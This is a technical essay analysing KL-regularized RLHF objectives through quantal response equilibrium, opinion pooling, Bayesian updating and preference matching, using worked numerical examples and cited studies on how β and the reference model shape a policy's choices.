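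The gap between 1.313 and 0.731 is 0.582, which is the entropy of the 73/27 policy. In the tastes account, an entropy bonus therefore measures a real benefit, namely the average disturbance of whichever option the person picked. This also changes how one should judge the agent that usually gave up a sure reward of 1 for ten actions worth 0.9 each. With the entropy bonus at β = 0.1, the value of choosing among the ten was 1.13. That is right for somebody whose tastes vary in this way, because one of the ten will probably suit them when they choose, but the choice is worth only 0.9 to somebody whose disturbances are mistakes.

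With costly precision, the person gets 0.731 from the choices but loses 0.111 to effort, leaving 0.620. Concentrating hard enough to choose A every time would leave only 0.307, so the person is right not to try. Removing B would be better still, because choosing from one option takes no concentration. The figures for costly information are the same if the person knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. In that case, the benefit of removing the worse option comes from somebody who already knows which it is and removes it for free.

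| Explanation | Free choice | Worse option removed | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | 1.313 | 1 | −0.313 |
| Mistakes | 0.731 | 1 | +0.269 |
| Costly precision | 0.620 | 1 | +0.380 |
| Costly information | 0.620 | 1 | +0.380 |

The disturbances could also be part taste and part error. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses work by Goldin and Reck on default options, in which only a fraction of the apparent burden of departing from the default reduces people's actual welfare. Similarly, if a fraction f of every disturbance here is real taste and the rest is error, the person still chooses A 73% of the time, but free choice is worth 0.731 + 0.582f. Removing B therefore helps if f is below about 46% and harms if it is above.

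In games, mistakes don't always make the players worse off, because each player's mistakes change what the others do. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim compensation for a lost item. Both receive the lower of the two claims, adjusted by a small reward for whoever claimed less and a penalty for whoever claimed more. Each person does best by claiming slightly less than the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest claim allowed. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability on the highest claims. Both players then earn far more than they would if neither made mistakes.

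### Can QRE fit anything?

Before asking what a fitted QRE implies about preferences, one might ask whether it could have failed to fit. Haile and colleagues proved that it couldn't have without further assumptions about the disturbances. For any finite game and any choice probabilities that give each action some chance, there are disturbances averaging zero that make those probabilities a QRE. This holds even if the disturbances for different actions must be independent, or if they can be correlated but must all have the same distribution.

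In an example from Goeree and colleagues, a person chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. Only the worse option has a disturbance, which is +2 with probability p and otherwise negative, just large enough to bring the average to zero. The person then chooses the worse option with probability p. If p = 0.9, the negative disturbance is −18, and the person takes the worse option 90% of the time and is still technically in a QRE.

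Haile and colleagues conclude that, with disturbances this flexible, one can't learn anything about average payoffs from choices in a single game. This matters for inferring rewards from behaviour, though they present it as a problem for testing QRE and not as an objection to the idea. The logit form does rule out some patterns of choice, but sometimes fewer than one might expect. In a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, it allows almost no play of one action but nearly any split between the other two, as long as the Nash action is played at least as often as the other.

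In reply, Goeree and colleagues placed restrictions directly on the choice probabilities. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs. Raising an action's payoff while the others stay the same must make it more likely, and an action with a higher average payoff must be more likely than one with a lower average payoff. They show that only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy these conditions in a version of matching pennies where the row player wins 9 instead of 1 for one of the two matches.

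Regular QRE also restricts play in Ochs's game. The row player must choose their first action at least half the time, and the column player must choose theirs between 20% and 50% of the time. This region covers 15% of the possible pairs of choice probabilities. Play in the first three blocks of rounds falls inside it, and play in the last block falls outside. So the early fits are informative even without the logit formula.

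In a later primer, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), the same economists go further and call the criticism irrelevant, because practically everyone who applies QRE assumes independent disturbances with the same distribution. That seems a fair defence of the published fits, but it is weaker as evidence about preferences, because people make that assumption mainly for convenience.

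The requirement that better actions be more likely also makes more sense if the disturbances are mistakes than if they are tastes. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 on average, and the disturbances are normally distributed with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. A person then takes the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues regard violations of this requirement as a weak form of "anti-rationality". That label is understandable if the disturbances are errors, but if they are tastes, the person is occasionally very keen on the first option and almost never has a reason to settle for the second.

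### Evidence from several games

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the disturbances fixed. Melo and colleagues did this for several versions of matching pennies without assuming the logit form. With two actions, their test amounts to checking that an action doesn't become less common when its payoff advantage grows. They rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for more than half of the participants they couldn't reject it. This suggests that people differ too much for one set of disturbances to describe them all, and that a β fitted to a group may not describe any of its members.

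Goeree and colleagues point out that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. In an experiment by Laury and Holt, raising the payoffs from a few dollars to several hundred didn't make choices less variable. Tastes of a fixed size don't easily explain this, because they should matter less as the stakes rise. Nor does a fixed price of information, because Matějka and McKay's agent learns more and errs less when there is more to gain. Misjudgements in proportion to the amounts involved would explain it better, although some tastes, such as attitudes to risk, could also scale with the stakes.

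The tastes and mistakes accounts use the same equation for v, so if they also use the same disturbances, they predict the same choices in every game and no choice data can distinguish them. The cost-based accounts can also be hard to separate from tastes. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, 2015) proves that with two options, choice models based on a penalty and those based on random tastes can produce exactly the same behaviour. With three or more, the penalty models are more general, because they allow improving one option to make another more popular.

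Economists can derive the logit form without deciding what the randomness is. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) derives it from conditions on behaviour, the most distinctive of which is that players treat unrelated games separately. Logit choice has this property because exp((u + w)/β) = exp(u/β) · exp(w/β), so adding an unrelated game with payoff w to a game with payoff u doesn't change the choice probabilities in the original game.

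How often people choose A isn't enough to show whether their tastes vary or they make mistakes, so one would have to ask them about the choice itself. In the example with A and B, a person with varying tastes would pay up to 0.313 to keep B available, while a person who knew they were prone to mistakes would pay up to 0.269 to have B removed. Asking people whether they regret a choice after seeing the payoffs worked out might also help.

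### When an engineer sets β and the anchor

An economist fits β to a person's behaviour, whereas a developer training a language model chooses β and the reference model, then searches for the policy that maximizes the resulting objective. With β = 1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the policy gives B 27% of the time because that maximizes the developer's objective.

Variation in people's tastes doesn't justify a model that varies its answers at random. The gain of 0.313 in the tastes account depends on the person knowing their own disturbance when they choose, whereas a model's random pick doesn't depend on which users want B today. The model can therefore match how often people would choose each response without giving each person the one they would have chosen. Even if users' tastes vary exactly as the formula assumes, such a model gives them 0.731 on average, which is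 less than the 1 they would get if it always gave A.

A reference model that favors one option is even harder to describe as a taste. If it gives B nine times as often as A, the formula treats B as if it had an extra 2.2 points at β = 1 and an extra 4.4 at β = 2. The developer would have to believe that users' average extra liking for B doubles whenever their tastes become twice as variable.

"Mistake" isn't quite the right word either, because nothing tried to give A and failed. But if the reward captures everything people want, welfare is calculated the same way as for mistakes, and the policy loses 0.269.

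The costly-precision account applies only if choosing more precisely uses some real resource. A trained model needs no more computation to give A every time than to give it 73% of the time. The account fits better if a developer samples drafts from the reference model until one is acceptable, as in the search that Ortega and colleagues describe. But the computation grows with the number of drafts, while the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that number. If the reference model produces A once in a billion attempts, insisting on A takes about a billion drafts, but the KL divergence is only 20.7 nats. Ortega and Braun left to future work the question of how their cost relates to ordinary computing time and memory.

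Rational inattention, in which learning about the options takes effort, looks more promising because developers are unsure which responses are good, but it requires a default that the reference model may not provide. If A is known to be better, a rationally inattentive agent has nothing to learn and always gives A. A 50/50 default makes sense only if A and B seem equally promising before the agent investigates. More generally, the default has to equal the agent's average choice across the situations it can't yet tell apart, and it has to change when β changes. There is no particular reason to expect a reference model from an earlier stage of training to meet either condition, and developers usually keep the same one when they adjust β.

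The policy's optimality doesn't settle the matter because, as Ortega and colleagues remark in a footnote, one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal. A developer who wanted to use one of the economists' explanations would need to justify β and the anchor by something outside the formula, such as the actual price of generating another draft or a prior estimate of which responses are likely to be good.

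## Is a KL-anchored policy a compromise between raters and the reference model?

The economists' accounts explain why one agent with one set of payoffs behaves randomly, but calling the policy a compromise requires two parties with different aims. The training objective can seem to involve two, because it can be rearranged so that the reference model scores outputs much as a rater would.

### The reference model as a second judge

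Separating the two logarithms in the KL penalty gives

J(π) = E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β H(π)

Each response now has a combined score equal to its reward, which comes from the raters, plus β times its log-probability under the reference model. This is like adding a second judge's marks with weight β. The rest of the objective is an entropy bonus. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this split to argue that the KL penalty has two separate effects, favouring text that is likely under the reference model and keeping the output varied.

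Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, while the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. B's log-probability under the reference model is higher by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.197. Each response's score is its reward plus β times its reference log-probability. At β = 1, B leads by 1.792, and the policy gives A 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, A leads by 0.186. The entropy bonus is also smaller, so the policy favors the higher-scoring response more strongly and gives A 86.5% of the time. The scores are equal at β ≈ 0.185.

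A KL-anchored policy does look like the result of a negotiation between raters and the reference model, with β determining how much weight each gets. The comparison extends easily to more parties. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) penalizes distance from several reference models, which is equivalent to penalizing distance from a weighted geometric average of them. A KL-anchored policy is also efficient, since no other policy earns more reward while staying as close to the reference model.

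One can argue that the policy always lies between what the raters want and what the reference model does. If the raters want as much reward as possible, they want A every time, while the reference model gives A 10% of the time. Every positive β produces a policy between these two, and A's share rises steadily as β falls.

This counts the majority's choice as everyone's, but B won 40% of the comparisons. If the raters' position is the 60/40 split they reported, then at β = 0.1 the policy gives A more often than either the raters or the reference model does. It matches the raters' 60% only near β = 0.156, and that value depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave A 30% of the time, the matching β would be 0.324. If it gave A more than 60% of the time, no β would produce a match.

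### When both sides agree

Suppose raters prefer A 90% of the time and the reference model also gives A 90% of the time. Since the two already agree, a compromise should give A 90% of the time too. At β = 1, the policy gives A 98.8% of the time, because the two odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1. A smaller β raises that share, and no finite β brings it down to 90%.

Combining several people's probabilities into one set is called opinion pooling. The method most like the anchored policy is the geometric, or logarithmic, pool. It raises each party's probabilities to the power of that party's weight, multiplies them together and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights also sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that such a pool preserves unanimity, so if two parties both give an event a 90% probability, the pool does too. With equal weights,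 probabilities of 60% and 10% combine to give 29%.

The anchored policy has almost the same form. Let p(y) be proportional to exp(r(y)), which for two responses is the raters' split. Then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

The powers are 1 and 1/β, so their sum is always more than 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the sum between 11 and 101.

A real compromise would need a slightly different objective. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that the logarithmic pool minimizes the average KL divergence to the parties' distributions. So suppose a developer penalized distance from the raters' split with a weight of 1 and distance from the reference model with a weight of β. Apart from a constant, the developer would be maximizing

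E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + (1 + β) H(π)

This is the standard objective with one extra unit of entropy. The standard version omits that entropy because it treats the reference model as a distribution to stay near and the raters' scores as a quantity to maximize. With the extra entropy, the policy in the original example gives A 29% of the time at β = 1 and 54% at β = 0.1. It always stays between 10% and 60%, and if the raters and the reference model both put A at 90%, the policy does too.

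*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty in ordinary training as opposing a pull towards a few outcomes. It describes the penalty as interpolating between two kinds of behaviour only after changing the reward term so that, by itself, the term would produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

The difference also appears when the reference model is evenly split. If raters prefer A 60% of the time and the reference model gives each response half the time, an equal-weight geometric pool gives A 55% of the time. The anchored policy at β = 1 gives A 60% of the time, the same as the raters' rate. If the reference model were a party that wanted an even split, it would have pulled that figure below 60%.

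### When agreement should count as extra evidence

The combined probability should sometimes be more extreme than either party's. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all put a 90% probability on the same event. If each expert raised a much lower initial figure because of private information, the group has more evidence than any member, and its probability should be above 90%. If they all used the same information, it should stay at 90%. For private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. With no shared background information, this is what the anchored policy does at β = 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats log-odds as units of evidence, so a logarithmic pool averages the parties' evidence, while multiplying the probabilities adds it up.

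*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out when multiplying the odds is correct. Both reports must be calibrated probabilities that start from the same prior, and their evidence must be independent given the true answer. If the shared prior isn't 50/50, one must also divide the product by the prior odds once, or the prior counts twice.

Raters and a reference model seem unlikely to meet these conditions. In the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, the reference model had learned from summaries that people wrote, and the raters presumably valued many of the same things as those writers. If the model rarely produces garbled text and raters also mark it down, the same objection counts twice in the policy. That is harmless for garbled text, but a shared bias, such as a liking for confident answers, would also count twice.

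Pooling theorists test for this kind of double counting with a condition called external Bayesianity. If everybody learns the same fact, updating their opinions before pooling them should give the same result as updating the pooled opinion afterwards. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a theorem that only logarithmic pools with weights summing to one meet this condition, among rules where the pooled value for an option depends only on that option and the parties' probabilities for it. The anchored policy fails because its weights sum to more than one. If a new fact doubles each side's odds on A, the geometric pool's odds also double, but the anchored policy's odds rise fourfold at β = 1 and about two-thousandfold at β = 0.1.

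Pooling beliefs is also different from choosing what to do. If the raters and the reference model really offered independent evidence about which response is better, and together that evidence made A 98.8% likely to be the better one, the sensible policy would be to give A every time. Giving B 1.2% of the time would need a separate reason.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the anchored policy as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This reading doesn't need the reference model to be a second party to a compromise. It also explains why an output gains support when the prior and the evidence both favor it. They want the model to sample from the posterior rather than just choose the most probable output, because they think of a language model as a generator of varied text.

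"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" notes that models lose fluency and variety without a KL penalty. It also cites Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model to match a target distribution instead of maximizing reward and gets results comparable to those of RL with a KL penalty. The paper concludes that the penalized method works because it matches a distribution. This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that the particular posterior implied by the KL penalty is the right one.

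Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, which is the probability of some observation under each hypothesis. Here, the observation would have to be exp((r(A) − r(B))/β) times as likely if the response is A as if it is B. For any reward with an upper limit, one can invent an event with the right probabilities, but applying Bayes' rule also requires that someone observed it.

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, the event to condition on is that the answer is right. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on this event. In one of his examples, the reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and is otherwise wrong. Conditioning on correctness raises these to 20%, 44% and 36%, leaving their relative odds unchanged. β then only controls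 how strictly the policy applies the condition, and Dymetman shows that a developer can choose a target success rate instead. In this example, β = 1 gives a success rate of 73%, and a rate of 99% needs a β of about 0.22. The Bayesian reading seems right here, at least for the exact optimum. Dymetman warns that when β is small, a network that can't represent the conditioned distribution may concentrate on a few correct answers.

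Human preferences come in degrees, so the event to condition on is harder to identify. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose calling a response good if a rater would prefer it to a benchmark response, such as a polite refusal when the aim is harmlessness. They want the policy to produce what the reference model would produce, given that the response is good. It follows that training should maximize the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Bradley–Terry scores, by contrast, are meaningful only through their differences, which give the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another.

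The choice matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 10, while training on Wang and colleagues' version multiplies them by 1.01. In the A/B example, if the benchmark is as good as B, then A has a 60% probability of being good and B has a 50% probability. Their version therefore raises the odds of A by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the policy gives A 12% of the time instead of 14%. Their version also worked considerably better than raw scores when they trained models to be helpful and harmless. This somewhat supports the Bayesian reading, although the gain may have come simply from rewarding extreme scores less.

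None of this explains a β of 0.1. At that value, the raters' 60/40 split multiplies the odds on A by 1.5^10, or about 58. If each rater picks the better response 60% of the time, one vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5. Reaching 58 would take ten independent votes, all for A, and nobody collected those votes. A small β might still be reasonable if the disagreement is random error, because asking enough people would then settle which response is better. Slocum and colleagues accept this point and compare the effect to a majority vote. But if 40% of people like B more, asking more people would only confirm the 60/40 split.

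### Updating without a likelihood

A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that a likelihood isn't necessary. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that one can validly update a prior with a loss function, and that this reduces to Bayes' rule when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) describes KL-anchored training as a "generalized Bayes update" of this kind, in which exp(r/β) is only a "pseudo-likelihood".

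This claim is weaker than it may sound, because such an update doesn't always yield a belief. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that it does so only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise it yields a "decision posterior", an optimal rule for choosing at random, given the losses. The anchored policy fits the description of a decision posterior well, but its optimality doesn't justify the objective, just as optimality didn't in the economists' models.

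The scale of the loss is also a problem. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that probabilities have to add up to 1 but a loss can have any scale, so someone has to calibrate it against the prior. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) does this by matching the amount of information in the posterior to the amount that a separate resampling method finds in the data. Developers would need a similar calibration for β, and tuning it until the model performs well doesn't provide one.

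The raters also did not judge how far to move from the prior, which is what a likelihood determines. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the anchored optimum exactly equals a chosen target. The reward there is a correction to the reference model, positive for outputs that it produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The same method works for other targets. Suppose the reference model produces A 10% of the time and B 90%, and the target is 60% A and 40% B. At β = 1, A's reward has to be 2.60 higher than B's, which would mean raters preferring A 93% of the time. But raters compare the two texts without knowing how often the reference model writes either one. They report which they like better, and the formula uses that answer as a correction to the reference model.

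### Is a probability of producing text a preference?

The compromise reading treats log π_ref(y) as the second judge's utility. This is defensible because an economist who fitted a logit model to the reference model's choices among responses would recover these log-probabilities as the utilities, up to a scale and a constant.

The problem with it is visible in individual texts. Suppose the reference model answers a question with "yes" 10% of the time, always in the same words, and with "no" 90% of the time, spread evenly over a hundred wordings. Each wording of "no" has a probability of 0.9%. The second judge gives the "yes" a mark of −2.30 and every "no" a mark of −4.71. This judge therefore ranks "yes" above every "no", even though the model answers "no" nine times out of ten, which is the same problem as with the red and yellow buses.

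The policy doesn't make this mistake. With equal rewards it still answers "no" 90% of the time, because the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over the hundred wordings. But that bonus isn't part of either judge's marks. A judge whose utility was log π_ref(y) would want the single most probable text every time, not a policy that resembles the reference model. The KL penalty makes sense as a whole, but splitting it produces a judge with aims that nobody has.

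Length causes a similar distortion. If each token has a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens is about a million times as probable as one of 120. At β = 0.1, the reference model's score then favours the shorter response by 1.39 points, enough to cancel out an 80% preference among raters for the longer one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. One response's share of the pair's total probability under the reference model was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preference probability was much more often in between. They are unsure why but suggest differences in length. If these shares were preferences, the reference model would overwhelmingly prefer one answer in most pairs, which seems implausible if the shares mainly reflect length.

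A compromise should also leave each party better off than if the other had got its way completely. The people whose writing shaped the reference model may well have had preferences about what it produces, but we can't infer from how often a text appears whether they would gain from seeing more of it.

### β as an exchange rate

If β is an exchange rate, it converts log-probability into reward. At β = 0.1, a response that is ten nats less likely under the reference model needs one more point of reward to get the same combined score. The rate is only meaningful if a point of reward is meaningful, and under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a point depends on how consistently raters choose. Suppose careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, and hurried raters, who care just as much about the difference, prefer it 60% of the time. The reward gap is 1.39 for the careful raters and 0.405 for the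 hurried ones, so with the same β, the careful raters' opinion counts more than three times as much.

β also sets the entropy bonus, so a developer can't reduce the reference model's influence without making the output less varied. Slocum and colleagues avoid this by giving the two terms separate weights. It would be odd for a single number to be the right answer to both questions.

Another defence starts with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. β is then the rate at which reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Early practice was close to this. When Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a chosen distance, their program adjusted β by up to 2% at a time, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. But β defined this way doesn't measure how much anyone cares about the reference model. In the A/B example, a limit of 0.75 nats lets the policy give A 60% of the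 time whether raters prefer A 51% or 99% of the time, while β rises from 0.015 to 1.77. With many prompts under one limit, the policy can move further where raters feel more strongly, but doubling all the rewards would still double β and leave the policy unchanged.

In practice, β may not matter much as a rate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance. Lambert reports that several recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty towards a reference model. When his own team trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

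The work on pooling suggests one principled way to choose β. Tammet and colleagues show that if a source exaggerates its log-odds by some factor, its correct weight is one divided by that factor. So β = 2 would suit a reward model that doubles the true log-odds, and β = 0.1 would suit one that understates them tenfold. A developer could estimate this factor by comparing the reward model's predictions with raters' choices on new pairs. But a reward model that has learned to predict those choices should already be roughly calibrated, which would put β near 1. That is ten to a hundred times the values that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical.

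## Can a regularizer make the policy match human preferences?

With an even anchor and β = 1, a response that raters prefer 60% of the time appears 60% of the time in the anchored policy. Xiao and colleagues treat this kind of agreement as the goal of training. They call a policy preference matching when it gives each response as often as people would choose it:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and for a longer list it is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to picking one option from many.

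A policy trained on reward alone can't match preferences, because it gives the top-scoring response every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Matching them therefore requires a regularizer, and Xiao and colleagues worked out which regularizers achieve this.

### Why the entropy bonus needs a weight of one

Suppose a developer adds a term R(π(y)) to the reward of each response, where R is any smooth function of the response's probability. The policy then maximizes

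Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))]

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

r(y) + d/dπ [π R(π)] = constant

In a matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants don't affect the solution. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does C₂/π, because averaging over the policy multiplies it by π and leaves C₂ for each response. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 is therefore the only regularizer of this form that makes the policy match human preferences.

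How closely the policy matches human preferences depends heavily on the regularizer's weight. At a weight of 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2 in the policy, and Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

A KL penalty with β = 1 corresponds to R = −log π + log π_ref(y). The second term affects the policy unless the anchor is uniform, which is why the policy with the 10/90 anchor gave A 14% of the time instead of matching the raters' 60%.

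The policy fails to reproduce the raters' choices even when the reward reproduces them perfectly. Xiao and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work that attributed skewed models to overfitted reward models or to using a single reward for people who disagree.

### Preference collapse

A lopsided enough anchor can outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose it gives A 1% of the time and B 99%, and raters prefer A 90% of the time. At β = 1, the policy gives A only 8% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and describe it as the model disregarding minority opinions. In this example, though, the majority's preferred response is the one that nearly vanishes, because the anchor so heavily favors B. With an even anchor and a small β, the minority's preferred response nearly vanishes instead. At β = 0.1, a response that 70% of raters prefer appears more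 than 99% of the time.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the term in a second sense, for training without any KL penalty, where the policy gives only the top-scoring response.

Judging by the pairs of responses that Xiao and colleagues generated, lopsided anchors are common, perhaps because responses differ in length.

Could a different penalty avoid the problem? KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure distance by averaging some function of the ratio π/π_ref. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) suggested that others in the family might preserve more variety. For any of them, the optimum has the form

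π(y) = π_ref(y) × g((r(y) − λ)/β)

where g is an increasing function that depends on the divergence, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards get the same multiple of their anchor probabilities, so they keep the anchor's odds. Matching would require equal shares. Using KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref), for example, raises A's share in the 10/90 example from 14% to 15%, still a long way from 60%. Even with a uniform anchor, the other divergences fail, because only KL makes g an exponential.

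### Entropy over all possible text

Xiao and colleagues tried the entropy bonus on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The OPT model stopped producing readable text, and its perplexity was 2,343, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. A perplexity of 7 means that the model typically gives each token it writes a probability of about one in seven. The Llama model's perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15, but one of its sample outputs was mostly the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

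Better training wouldn't necessarily have helped. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are meaningless. Suppose there were only a million meaningless strings for each sensible one. A sensible response would have to score 13.8 points higher than a meaningless one for the policy to write sensible responses even half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, raters would then choose the sensible response 999,999 times in a million. So a policy can match preferences exactly and still write nonsense half the time. The reward model is also unlikely to score meaningless strings accurately, since raters hardly ever see them.

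The researchers' solution was to use a threshold on the reference model's probability to determine which responses count as text. The policy gets the entropy bonus with a weight of 1 for responses above the threshold, and the usual KL penalty applies to those below it. In theory, the policy's relative odds among the responses above the threshold then match the raters' preferences and are no longer affected by the reference model.

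The researchers generated two responses to each test prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's. The matching divergence is the average KL divergence between these two distributions, so a lower value means a closer match. Each cell below gives the value for the KL penalty first and the conditional method second.

| Model | β | Threshold | Matching divergence | Length in tokens | Entropy |
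|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.53 → 1.37 | 131 → 246 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from the first and last rows, which use different values of β. In these experiments, β also divides the reward in the target, so the two rows have different target preferences. The improvements in the middle rows are about 10% and 24%.

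The policies are still far from matching human preferences. If a policy put all its probability on one response in every pair, a divergence of 1.57 would mean that the reward model typically gave that response a 21% chance of winning. The measure may be somewhat unfair, because it compares the probabilities of exact strings, which depend heavily on length.

The responses also became about twice as long, and their entropy fell, which is odd for a method based on an entropy bonus. The threshold may explain the extra length. It presumably applies to each token, because whole responses almost never have a probability as high as 0.3. Compared with the KL penalty, the method then adds −log π_ref, which is never negative, to the reward for every token above the threshold, so longer responses accumulate more of these bonuses. Xiao and colleagues suggest that entropy fell because the policy concentrates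 on text above the threshold.

### Counting paraphrases

The problem with nonsense is an extreme case of a more general one. A simple test for the general problem is to replace an answer with two paraphrases that people like equally and check whether their combined share differs from the original answer's.

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, a matching policy gives A 60% of the time. If A is then split into two wordings, each with A's reward, the odds of A against B double from 1.5 to 3 and A's total share rises to 75%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is the same problem as in the red and yellow buses example, and it affects the definition of preference matching itself, since the Plackett–Luce model makes the same prediction about people.

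With a KL penalty, the result depends on how much probability the anchor gives each wording. If the two wordings split A's original anchor probability, their combined share equals A's original share for any β. In that case the anchored policy passes the test, although the share it preserves may be far from the raters' 60%.

Slocum and colleagues propose giving entropy its own weight, α, which makes the policy proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α), where p is the raters' split. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy in the 10/90 example gives A 55% of the time, close to the raters' 60%. But splitting A into two equally likely wordings multiplies its odds by 2^0.9, or about 1.87, so this version almost completely fails the test.

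An entropy bonus thus favors answers that can be worded in many ways. If "yes" has one wording, "no" has a hundred, and raters like all 101 equally, a matching policy outputs some form of "no" about 99% of the time.

One can get both properties by correcting for the anchor's probability of each meaning instead of each string. At β = 1, the corrected reward for a response is its original reward minus the logarithm of the anchor's total probability for all responses with the same meaning. If wordings of the same answer have equal rewards, each answer gets the raters' share, and the anchor only divides that share among the wordings. In the 10/90 example, the reward gap becomes 2.60, the same correction that the method in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* requires. However, someone has to decide which responses mean the same thing.

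### When should a model answer in proportion to opinion?

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match human preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. This restriction seems right but incomplete. If 40% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a true one, nobody should want the model to give the false answer 40% of the time.

Their example is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain cares whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. If it asks a preference-matching model once, it gets the name of one dish and learns almost nothing about the split. It would do better with a model that always replied that about 80% of customers would choose the meat dish, which involves no randomness.

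Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They worry that a model that gives the first answer 99% of the time would reinforce the dominant view. This worry is fair if the model must name one option. In ordinary conversation, though, it can describe all four, so every user sees the minority views. If it instead gave each user one answer at the survey's rates, only one user in ten would see the least popular view.

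Random answers are easier to justify when each output must give a single answer and someone will use many outputs, as with simulated survey respondents, synthetic training data or fiction. When Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model to write a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the doctor's name and the relationship. Variety also helps with repeated attempts at a hard problem. If 60% of preferred solutions use one kind of geometry, the rest use another, and only the second works, a model that always follows the majority will fail however often it tries. But the best mix for repeated attempts depends on each method's chance of success, which may differ from the raters' split.

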